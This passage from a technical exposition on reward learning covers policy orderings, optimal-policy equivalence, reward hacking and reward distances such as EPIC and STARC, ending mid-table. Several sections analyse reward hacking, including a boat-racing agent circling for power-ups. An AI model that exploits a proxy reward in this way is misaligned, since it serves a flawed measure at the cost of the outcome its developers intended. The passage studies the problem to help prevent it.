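Now average the occupancy measures of $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. By convexity some policy has this average as its occupancy measure, and by linearity its return under $R_1$ is exactly the right-hand side. So it ties with $\pi$ under $R_1$. It must then tie with $\pi$ under $R_2$ as well, which gives

$$J_2(\pi) = \lambda J_2(\pi^+) + (1-\lambda) J_2(\pi^-)$$

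with the same $\lambda$. Both returns lie the same fraction of the way from worst to best, whichever policy $\pi$ is. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$, where

$$a = \frac{J_2(\pi^+) - J_2(\pi^-)}{J_1(\pi^+) - J_1(\pi^-)} > 0.$$

The rest of the proof uses the difference in expected rewards after scaling $R_1$ by $a$, $D(s,a') = \bar R_2(s,a') - a\bar R_1(s,a')$, where $a'$ is an action. If $D$ were the reward, every policy would have expected return $b$, including the one that chooses all actions with equal probability. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ for that policy under $D$.

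Suppose that in some state $s$ one action were worth more than $V(s)$. The agent could then take that action whenever it was in $s$ and choose at random everywhere else. It would gain on every visit to $s$ and lose nothing elsewhere. Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable, so the agent does visit $s$ with positive probability, and its return would exceed $b$. Since that is impossible, no action is worth more than $V(s)$. But $V(s)$ is the average over all the actions, so every action must be worth exactly $V(s)$:

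$$D(s,a') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a')}[V(S')] = V(s).$$

Rearranging gives $D(s,a') = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')]$, the expected shaping term for the potential $\Phi = -V$. So scaling $R_1$ by $a$ and then shaping it with $-V$ gives the same expected rewards as $R_2$. Any remaining difference is a redistribution, which completes the proof.

Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2024 paper with Abate, gives a somewhat different proof. He asserts in one line that any change of $J$ that keeps the order has the form $aJ + b$, the step that the averaging argument supplies, and proves the other half by counting dimensions. The rewards that give every policy the same return as $R_1$ form a flat space with $|S||A|(|S|-1) + |S| - 1$ dimensions. The rewards obtained by redistributing $R_1$ and shaping it with potentials that average 0 at the start form a space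 inside that one with the same number of dimensions, so the two spaces are the same.

### Sizes as well as ranks

A ranking of all policies determines the reward up to a scale factor and changes that shift every policy's expected return by the same amount, because the ranking includes policies that choose actions at random. For example, in an environment with one state and three actions, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 rank the actions the same way as rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, and have the same optimal policy.

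An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between the best and worst actions earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that always takes the middle action earns 0.9 per step under one reward and 0.1 under the other, so the two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders. The rewards are OPT-equivalent but not ORD-equivalent. Anyone who knew the full ranking could recover the middle action's reward by finding the mixture of the best and worst actions that ties with always taking the middle one. That mixture takes the best action 90% of the time under one reward and 10% of the time under the other.

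Rankings of deterministic policies alone contain much less information. A finite environment has only $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, so there are finitely many ways to rank them, with or without ties. But there are infinitely many ORD classes, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

The same argument works in the two-state environment, where every occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of "go, then stay", "always go" and "always stay". The returns of these three policies therefore determine all the others, and the ranking depends only on which of the three is best, which is worst, and how far the third lies between them. Under B, "always go" is in the middle, 93% of the way from the worst return ($-10$) to the best (0). Under B′, "always stay" is in the middle, 40% of the way up. Under A, "always go" and "always stay" tie for worst, so a reward is ORD-equivalent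 to A if and only if "go, then stay" has the highest return and the other two tie.

Economists measure how much someone values an outcome in the same way, by asking which lottery between a better and a worse outcome they would accept in its place. Two utility functions give the same preferences among all lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Skalse compares the ordering theorem with this result but warns that the match is imperfect, because policies cannot produce every lottery over trajectories (the possible histories of states and actions). If two rewards had to rank all lotteries over trajectories with a given first state alike, they could differ only by scaling and shaping. In the earlier example, redistribution also preserves the ranking of policies because no policy can guarantee that going from $s_1$ succeeds.

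The difference between ranks and sizes also matters in training language models, where developers usually collect judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm given only such judgements can always pick the best available model. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous error in a medical answer, and a second improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical fix is worth 100 and each improvement in style only 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay for improvements in responses, and collected more than 25,000 answers. A language model is itself a random policy, since it gives each possible response to a prompt some probability, so the missing sizes could be worked out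 from a complete ranking of models, but not from rankings of the responses to each prompt.

### Rays and cones

The theorem also gives a picture of how the two relations divide up the rewards. A reward function consists of $|S||A||S|$ numbers, one for each transition. Redistribution can vary $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ of these dimensions, because for each state and action it can set all but one of the rewards freely. Shaping accounts for another $|S|$, one for the potential of each state. The two don't overlap, since a shaping term whose expected value is 0 everywhere leaves all values unchanged, which forces the potential to be 0. What remains has

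$$|S||A||S| - |S||A|(|S|-1) - |S| = |S|(|A|-1)$$

dimensions. In this smaller space only scaling is left, and scaling moves a point along a straight line away from the origin or towards it. Each ORD class is thus a ray from the origin, apart from the class of rewards under which all policies tie, which is the origin itself.

For the two-state environment, the space has $2 \times (2-1) = 2$ dimensions, so it can be drawn as a plane. Every reward function has exactly one shaped version in which going from $s_1$ and staying in $s_2$ both have reward 0. The potential that produces it is the value of each state under "go, then stay". The two remaining rewards, $x$ for staying in $s_1$ and $y$ for going from $s_2$, are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Reward A becomes $(-0.5, -1.5)$, while B and B′ are already in this form, at $(-5, -1)$ and $(-1, -5)$. The three points lie on different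 rays from the origin.

The nine OPT classes divide the same plane as follows.

| Optimal in $s_1$ | Optimal in $s_2$ | Points in the plane | Shape | Member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | stay | $x<0$, $y<0$ | sector | A, B, B′ |
| stay | stay | $x>0$, $y<-x$ | sector | C′ |
| stay | go | $x>0$, $-x<y<3x$ | sector | C |
| go | go | $y>0$, $y>3x$ | sector | −C′ |
| both | stay | $x=0$, $y<0$ | ray | −1 for going from $s_2$ |
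| go | both | $x<0$, $y=0$ | ray | −C |
| stay | both | $x>0$, $y=-x$ | ray | −1 for going from $s_1$ |
| both | go | $x>0$, $y=3x$ | ray | −A |
| both | both | $x=y=0$ | origin | zero reward |

Four of the classes are sectors, each containing infinitely many rays and therefore infinitely many rankings. The boundaries between the sectors are rays where two actions tie. In higher dimensions the sectors become cones, which also consist of whole rays because positive scaling never changes which actions are optimal.

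The table also shows that two rewards can have the same best policies but different worst ones. A and B are in the same sector, but their negatives are not in the same class. The point for $-$B is $(5, 1)$, in the sector of C, while $-$A lies on the boundary of that sector. If two rewards are ORD-equivalent, their negatives are too, because negating a reward reverses its ranking of policies.

### When sharing the optimal policies is enough

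A reward that is OPT-equivalent to A can rank the other policies in infinitely many ways, but every reward that is OPT-equivalent to $-$A ranks all policies as $-$A does. The difference follows from the formula for OPT classes, $\bar R(s,a) = \psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(S')] - \delta(s,a)$. The $\psi$ terms amount to shaping with potential $-\psi$, so the ranking depends only on the penalties $\delta$. Under $\bar R$, a policy's return is a constant minus the sum of the penalties, each weighted by how often the policy takes the penalized action.

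Suppose the environment has $k$ suboptimal state-action pairs. With $k = 0$, all policies tie. With $k = 1$, there is a single penalty, and changing its size only rescales the reward. Policies then rank by how rarely they take the bad action, so the OPT class is a single ray. For $-$A, the bad action is staying in $s_2$. Skalse gives the example of one state and three actions, two of which are optimal.

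With $k \ge 2$, doubling one penalty and leaving the others alone keeps the optimal actions but moves the reward to a different ray. To see that the rays differ, take $\psi = 0$, so that both rewards give every state an optimal value of 0. If scaling, shaping and redistribution connected the two rewards, the potential would have to be 0 everywhere, because shaping subtracts the potential from the values. Only scaling could then change the penalties, and it changes them all by the same factor.

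So ORD-equivalence is strictly finer than OPT-equivalence whenever an environment allows two suboptimal state-action pairs. The number of suboptimal pairs is largest, at $|S|(|A|-1)$, when each state has a single optimal action. With at least two actions, this maximum is below 2 only if there is one state and two actions. Then the first action is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each case determines the whole ranking, so both relations have the same three classes. Skalse proves the general result by showing that every larger environment has uncountably many rankings but only finitely many sets of optimal policies.

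In larger environments, the set of optimal policies rarely determines the ranking of all policies, even when several actions tie for optimal in a state. An OPT class contains a single ranking if it has at most one suboptimal state-action pair, and there are $|S||A| + 1$ such classes. With ten states and three actions, that is 31 of about 282 million OPT classes.

### Where the agent starts

The ranking of policies under a given reward can change with the starting distribution. Under A, always going and always staying tie if the agent starts in $s_1$, but if it starts in $s_2$, always staying gets 2 and always going gets 0.

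Two rewards that are ORD-equivalent under one starting distribution are ORD-equivalent under any other, as long as the agent can reach every state from the first. By the theorem, some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one reward into the other, and none of these changes depends on the starting distribution. The reachability condition is necessary. If the agent started in $s_2$ and going from there always failed, the rewards in $s_1$ would not affect any return, so two rewards could differ in any way at $s_1$ and still rank all policies alike.

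All of this concerns policies that start from the same distribution. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, meant to be unaffected by shaping, for how well a reward reproduces a person's ranking of behaviours. The paper proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the comparison between two behaviours exactly when both have the same starting distribution.

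Shaping A can reverse a comparison between agents that start in different states. Suppose one agent starts in $s_1$ and follows "go, then stay", and another starts in $s_2$ and stays there. Under A they return 1 and 2. After shaping with a potential of 2 in $s_2$, they return 1 and 0, because shaping subtracts the potential only from the return of the agent that starts in $s_2$. For any two different starting distributions, a large enough potential with a higher average under one of them can reverse a comparison in this way. So when a person ranks recordings that begin in different states, two ORD-equivalent rewards can order the same recordings differently. This is why Muslimani and colleagues can guarantee that shaping leaves their score unchanged only if the behaviours in each compared pair start from the same distribution.

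## Which kind of agreement matters when the learned reward is optimised

Most people who learn a reward want to compute a policy with it. Skalse and colleagues note that, for this purpose, it is enough for the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. This argument assumes that people use the learned reward only to compute a policy, and that the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a policy with a high return, finds an optimal one. If both assumptions hold, the resulting policy is also optimal under the true reward, and how the learned reward ranks the other policies makes no difference.

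These premises support a weaker condition than OPT-equivalence, that every action optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true one. Suppose the true reward is $-$A, under which both actions are optimal in $s_1$ and only going is optimal in $s_2$. If the learned reward is $-$C′, the optimiser returns "always go", which is optimal under $-$A even though the two rewards are not OPT-equivalent. The converse condition guarantees nothing about the resulting policy. The zero reward satisfies it, because every action is optimal under the zero reward, but optimising that reward can produce any policy.

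The first premise fails for the health researcher, who wants to know what physicians value and never computes a policy. The second is doubtful even for the engineer. Skalse and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find a global optimum, and that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies.

### Stopping short of the optimum

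An environment with one state and three actions is enough to show what can go wrong.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learned reward D | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward E | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

With only one state, a policy's return is its average reward per step times a constant, so we can compare policies by average reward. Under the true reward, this average ranges from 0 to 1, so any loss in it equals the fraction of the range lost.

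D is OPT-equivalent to the true reward, so an optimiser that reaches the best policy under D loses no true reward. But if it starts from a policy that always chooses middle, discovers right before left, and stops there, the learned reward rises by 0.9 and the true reward falls by 0.9. E has a different best action from the true reward, yet optimising it fully leads to middle and loses only 0.1 of true reward. OPT-equivalence is therefore not necessary for a low loss, and it is sufficient only if the optimiser reaches the best policy.

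Random policies make the worst case for D slightly worse. An agent that chooses left 90% of the time and middle otherwise averages 0.99 under the true reward and 0.9 under D. Always choosing right also averages 0.9 under D, so an optimiser could switch to it without lowering the learned reward, and the true reward would fall by 0.99. The largest such loss of true reward under E is 0.19.

How close to the optimum must the optimiser get before OPT-equivalence helps? The penalties $\delta(s,a)$ give an answer, since their weighted sum is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best return. For two OPT-equivalent rewards the penalties fall on the same actions, so

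$$J^*_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;\le\; K\,\bigl(J^*_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{learned}}(\pi)\bigr), \qquad K = \max \frac{\delta_{\text{true}}(s,a)}{\delta_{\text{learned}}(s,a)},$$

where $J^*$ is the best return and the maximum runs over the suboptimal actions. For D, the ratio is 0.1 for middle and 10 for right, so $K = 10$. An agent within 0.01 of the best average under D loses at most 0.1 under the true reward, but an agent within 0.1 of it can lose everything. Since the definition of OPT-equivalence allows any positive penalties, $K$ can be arbitrarily large, and someone who has only the learned reward cannot calculate it.

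The same problem arises when the optimiser runs to completion but can search only some of the policies. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment cannot tell the states apart, so it must choose "go" with the same probability $p$ in both, which rules out "go, then stay". Under reward A the return is $2p(1-p)/(1+2p)$, which is highest, at 0.27, when $p$ is about 0.37. Under reward B, which is OPT-equivalent to A, the return is $(8p^2-10)/(1+2p)$, which is highest when $p = 1$. An agent that optimises B therefore always goes, and its return under A is 0, the lowest possible.

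A constraint can also rule out the optimal policy. If a safety rule forbids left in the three-action example, an agent that optimises D chooses right and gets a true reward of 0. An agent that optimises E chooses middle and gets 0.9, the highest true reward among the permitted actions.

Regularisation keeps the optimiser away from the top on purpose, by adding a term that rewards randomness or closeness to an earlier policy. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* mentions, regularised reward optimisation is how developers fine-tune language models after supervised training. Take the entropy bonus from the MCE model. In an environment with one state, the future is the same after every action, so the regularised policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(R/\alpha)$. These are the true averages that result from optimising each reward:

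| Reward optimised | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Choosing uniformly at random gives 0.63. At $\alpha = 0.5$, optimising D is worse than not optimising, because it moves probability from middle to right almost as fast as to left.

### The case for the full ordering

ORD-equivalence makes the second premise unnecessary. If the learned and true rewards rank all policies alike, every step that raises the learned return also raises the true return, wherever the optimiser starts and whenever it stops. If limited search or constraints rule out some policies, the best of those that remain are still the same under both rewards.

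The equation $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ from the ordering theorem also determines how much true return is lost if the search stops before finding the best policy. A policy whose learned return is 90% of the way from the worst to the best has a true return 90% of the way up as well. Under D, always choosing right has a learned return 90% of the way up but the lowest true return of any policy.

With regularisation, two ORD-equivalent rewards can still lead to different policies, since multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by $c$. But the agent still learns a policy that the true reward would have produced at a different $\alpha$. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the true reward lowers the true average only from 0.97 to 0.96.

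ORD-equivalence requires two rewards to agree even about bad policies that nobody would use. Two rewards for driving could agree about every sensible way to drive and still fail to be ORD-equivalent because they differ on which of two crashes is worse. The requirement can fairly be called too strict if the agent never crashes, but if it crashes occasionally, the sizes of the penalties affect which kind of crash optimisation makes rarer.

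D also ranks some near-optimal policies differently from the true reward. A policy that chooses left 98% of the time and middle otherwise averages 0.98 under D, while one that chooses left 90% of the time and right otherwise averages 0.99. An optimiser that moves from the first to the second gains 0.01 under D and loses about 0.1 of true reward, although both policies take the best action at least 90% of the time.

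Many data sources also contain too little information to determine a reward function up to ORD-equivalence. Most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues examined contain enough to compute an optimal policy, with noiseless comparisons the main exception. But an optimal demonstrator's behaviour seldom determines the ordering of policies. Requiring the ordering would therefore rule out data that are adequate for anyone who can optimise the reward fully.

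Skalse suggested in 2025 that a less demanding standard might be enough, under which two rewards need only have similar optimal policies. Whether E meets it depends on how similarity is measured. The optimal policies of E and the true reward have no action in common, so E fails if policies are compared by their actions, but it passes if they are compared by true return, which differs by only 0.1. D passes either way, since its optimal policy is exactly right. This standard no longer requires optimal policies to match exactly, but it still assumes that the optimiser finds an optimal policy for the learned reward.

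### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward, or proxy, leads to poor performance under the true reward. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse points out in his thesis that optimising a proxy can also make a good policy worse. A chess program that already plays well may get worse if it is rewarded for winning material, because it can learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

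Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. Unlike ORD-equivalence, unhackability allows two policies to tie under one reward and differ under the other. The zero reward is therefore unhackable with both A and $-$A, which are hackable with each other, so unhackability, like sharing an optimal policy, is not transitive.

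The definition makes no assumption about the optimiser's path because, according to the paper, deep reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, and a better optimiser can suddenly produce quite different behaviour. The paper cites experiments in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

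Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies, they are ORD-equivalent unless at least one of them is trivial, meaning that all policies have the same value under it. Over this set, unhackability is therefore not a useful compromise that is safe to optimise but easier to achieve than ORD-equivalence. In their abstract, they write that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Taken literally, that is too strong, since any reward is unhackable with twice itself. A trivial reward also doesn't have to be constant, as the two-state reward with values 0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5 showed.

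The averaging argument from the ordering theorem gives a short proof. Two non-trivial rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ that are unhackable relative to each other must share a best policy. Among the policies that are best under $R_1$, one with the highest return under $R_2$ is also best under $R_2$. Any policy that did better under $R_2$ would do worse under $R_1$, which would make the rewards hackable. By the same reasoning, they share a worst policy.

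We can mix the best and worst policies by averaging their occupancy measures, with weight $\lambda$ on the best. For any policy $\pi$, let $\lambda_1$ be the weight at which the mixture ties with $\pi$ under $R_1$, and $\lambda_2$ the weight at which it ties under $R_2$. If $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, the mixture with a weight halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under $R_1$ and worse under $R_2$, so the rewards are hackable. If $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$, that mixture is worse under $R_1$ and better under $R_2$, so the rewards are again hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, then, $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ for every policy. Each policy's return therefore lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, and the two rankings agree.

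Skalse, Howe and colleagues give this argument only for policies with memory, which can pick one of two policies at random at the start and then follow it throughout. They say it does not work for stationary policies, but it does if one averages occupancy measures instead of action probabilities.

Their own proof is more complicated but more general, covering any set of policies that has some volume in the space of action probabilities. Such sets include the policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, and the nearly deterministic policies, which take some action in each state with probability at least $\delta$, for any $\delta$ below 1. Ignoring bad policies, or very random ones, therefore does not make unhackability any easier to achieve.

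### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. For any reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with the original on that set but ranks its policies differently. The proof gradually changes the original reward into one that reverses some comparison. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first tie has a different ranking from the original but has not yet reversed any pair.

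In the three-action example, the path from the true reward to E reaches a tie between left and middle at (0.95, 0.95, 0). This reward is unhackable relative to the true one if only the three deterministic policies are allowed, but hackable if random policies are allowed too. Always choosing middle averages 0.95 under the tied reward, while choosing left 98% of the time and right otherwise averages 0.93. Under the true reward the order is reversed, with averages of 0.9 and 0.98.

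Even with a finite set of policies, it isn't obvious whether a simpler reward is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues imagine a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen, and can clean more than one. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives cleaning the attic alone a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

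Now suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for every room. This pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 in total, above cleaning only the kitchen. In both versions, cleaning all three rooms is the only optimal policy under both rewards, so the error matters only if the robot does not clean them all.

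An unhackable reward can still allow losses between policies it ranks equally. The reward (1, 0, 0) is unhackable with (1, 0.9, 0) on the deterministic policies, but it ranks middle and right equally, so an optimiser may drift from middle to right and lose 0.9 under (1, 0.9, 0). Skalse considers such drift much less worrying than a reward that ranks the worse policy higher. Drift does seem less likely to cause a loss, but the loss need not be smaller.

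### Whether the definition is too strict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as seriously as the reverse, but an optimiser is unlikely to find complicated behaviour that its reward does not favour. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change. Simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return are still a concern, because they can appear early in training and make the proxy look trustworthy before the true reward falls. The paper suggests counting only disagreements that reduce true return by more than some $\varepsilon$, or weighting disagreements by how likely the optimiser is to encounter them.

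*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than a given reference policy. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy in the three-action example chooses uniformly at random, which averages 0.63 under the true reward. E has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, and its optimal policy averages 0.9, so E is not hackable in this sense. D has a correlation of −0.34, so the definition does not apply to it, even though its optimal policy is the best one available.

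Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude from their result that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment. The claim that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable is hard to dispute, since a learned reward will almost never be exactly ORD-equivalent to the true one. But hackability alone does not show that a reward is unsafe to optimise. Although D and E are both hackable, a policy change that does not lower the learned return can lower the true return by 0.99 of its range under D and by at most 0.19 under E.

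## Measuring how nearly two rewards agree

Both equivalence relations only classify two rewards as equivalent or not, so neither measures how much safer E = (0.9, 1, 0) is than D = (1, 0, 0.9) as a stand-in for the true reward (1, 0.9, 0) in the three-action example. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object on these grounds to the framework of exact equivalence that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues set out in 2022. Under that framework, the data are inadequate if even one reward that fits them is not equivalent to the true one, however small the resulting loss. With a distance between rewards, one can ask how large the loss could be.

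The Euclidean, or $L_2$, distance between two rewards is the length of their difference. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why it does not measure how nearly the rewards agree. In one example, multiplying the true reward by 100 keeps its ranking of policies but gives a reward 133 away from the original. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are only 0.003 apart but rank all policies in opposite orders.

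One could instead test the learned reward on held-out data, but optimisation takes the agent into situations that those data do not cover. One could also train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, and if the policy does badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training caused the failure.

### EPIC

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that avoids these problems in 2020, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The user picks a distribution over states and another over actions. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving $s$ when the action and the next state come from these distributions, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over states. EPIC replaces each reward by

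$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

The standardised reward $C(R)$ is $R$ plus a constant and potential shaping with $m$ as the potential, so it ranks policies the same way as $R$. Shaping $R$ with another potential $\Phi$ beforehand doesn't change $C(R)$, because the resulting change in the averages $m$ cancels $\Phi$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over random transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance ranges from 0, when the standardised rewards are proportional, to 1, when they are exact opposites.

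Two rewards therefore have EPIC distance 0 exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive linear scaling. EPIC does not use the transition function $\tau$, so it cannot remove the third transformation in the ordering theorem, S′-redistribution.

### STARC in three steps

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to remove all three. STARC is a family of distances, all computed in the same way.

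The first step removes shaping and redistribution. One method is to fix a policy $\pi$, compute its value $V^\pi$ under the reward in question, and set

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr].$$

Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping with $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the value terms cancel the shaping. Any policy $\pi$ works, as long as it is the same for both rewards. Another method is to pick the reward with the smallest $L_2$ norm among all those that differ from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution.

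The second step divides the result by its length, which removes the scale. If the result is zero everywhere, it stays as it is. This step reduces each ORD class from a ray from the origin to a single point. The third step measures the distance between the two points.

If the environment has one state and $\pi$ chooses all actions equally often, the first step subtracts the mean. The table uses $L_2$ length throughout and halves the final distance so that the maximum is 1, as with EPIC.

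| | True reward | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1, 0.9, 0) | (1, 0, 0.9) | (0.9, 1, 0) |
| Minus its mean, 0.63 | (0.37, 0.27, −0.63) | (0.37, −0.63, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.37, −0.63) |
| Divided by its length, 0.78 | (0.47, 0.34, −0.81) | (0.47, −0.81, 0.34) | (0.34, 0.47, −0.81) |
| Distance from the true reward | 0 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

So D is about nine times as far from the true reward as E, even though D has the right optimal policy and E does not.

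In the two-state environment, if $\pi$ is "go, then stay", rewards A, B and B′ become the points $(-0.5,-1.5)$, $(-5,-1)$ and $(-1,-5)$ in the earlier plane. After scaling, B is 0.50 from A and B′ is 0.06 from A, although all three are OPT-equivalent. If $\pi$ is a coin-flipping policy, the distances are 0.50 and 0.10. The choices within the family can change the nonzero distances, but not which distances are 0.

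### Bounds on the worst loss

A distance is useful only if it limits what can go wrong. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that switches from a policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good under $R_2$, and ask how much return this can cost under $R_1$. They call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all such switches,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

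The bracket is the range of returns available under $R_1$, so the bound limits the fraction of that range that the agent can lose. A distance is complete if there is also a bound in the other direction. For some positive constant $L$, every pair of rewards must allow at least one such switch with

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L \cdot \bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

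Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and completeness means that a large distance never gives a false alarm.

All STARC distances are both sound and complete. For soundness, suppose that after standardising, no policy's return differs by more than $u$ between the two rewards. Switching policies without lowering the second return can then lower the first by at most $2u$, because the two returns can differ by $u$ at the old policy and by $u$ at the new one. Since return is linear in the reward, $u$ is at most a constant times the distance. For completeness, some policy's occupancy measure can be shifted in every direction that affects returns. The agent can therefore shift it at right angles to the second reward, which leaves the second return unchanged and lowers the first in proportion to the sine of the angle between the rewards.

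Any distance that is both sound and complete must be 0 exactly when two rewards are ORD-equivalent. If $d(R_1,R_2)=0$, soundness implies that a switch that does not lower the return under $R_2$ cannot lower it under $R_1$. Distances are symmetric, so the same holds with the rewards exchanged, and the two rankings agree. Conversely, if the rankings agree, no such switch lowers the return under $R_1$. The worst-case loss is then 0, and completeness forces the distance to be 0 as well. (If all policies tie under both rewards, the inequality is empty, and the definition of completeness separately requires distance 0.)

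This result depends on the definitions covering switches between every pair of policies, including switches from one poor policy to another that no finished optimisation would leave in place. Skalse (2025), in a summary of the paper also titled *STARC*, writes that the distance is small if and only if optimising either reward leads to similar outcomes. If optimising means reaching the best policy, D is a counterexample, because its distance is 0.82 but optimising it leads to exactly the right policy. The claim holds for the worst switch along the way, which under D loses 0.99 of the range. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

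The constants matter too, because a small distance can allow a large loss. B′ is only 0.06 from A. Suppose an agent picks one policy at the start and keeps it, choosing "go, then stay" with probability 0.4 and "always go" otherwise. (Some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure.) Its return under B′ is −2, the same as that of "always stay", so switching to "always stay" loses nothing under B′ but loses 0.4 under A, or 40% of the range. For E, a distance of 0.09 goes with a worst loss of only 19%. Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, so in this sense STARC cannot be much improved upon. But those factors depend on the environment, and one cannot read a STARC distance directly as a percentage of lost return.

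### What EPIC and DARD miss

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. The two-state environment gives a counterexample to soundness. Suppose we add 100 to both A and −A for choosing to stay in $s_1$ but ending up in $s_2$. That transition never happens, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But with uniform distributions over states and actions, the EPIC distance is only about 0.01, because the shared 100 dominates the correlation. The STARC distance is 1, the maximum.

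EPIC does satisfy a weaker bound, in which the $L_2$ length of $R_1$ replaces the range of its returns. Skalse and colleagues argue that this length is the wrong quantity to measure the loss against. In the example, the length is about 100 and the range is 1, so a bound of 0.01 times the length allows a loss about as large as the whole range.

For the second failure, suppose one reward function gives 1 if a certain action in $s_1$ leads to $s_1$, 0.1 if it leads to $s_2$, and 0 for any other action. Another reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Both rank policies by how often they take that action, whatever the transition probabilities. The two rewards are therefore ORD-equivalent, yet their EPIC distance is positive.

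Blake Wulfe and colleagues had already modified EPIC in 2022, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses $\tau$ to average over the next states that actions lead to, instead of over all states. But impossible transitions can still affect the distance. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does, so all policies are equally good. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance there, so DARD is not complete in every environment. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues did not disprove one, so whether it is sound remains open.

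### How well the distances predict regret

To see whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew 49,152 pairs of rewards, computed 223 measures for each pair, and checked how strongly each measure correlated with regret.

| Measure ($L_2$ for scaling and distance unless stated) | Correlation with regret |
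|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
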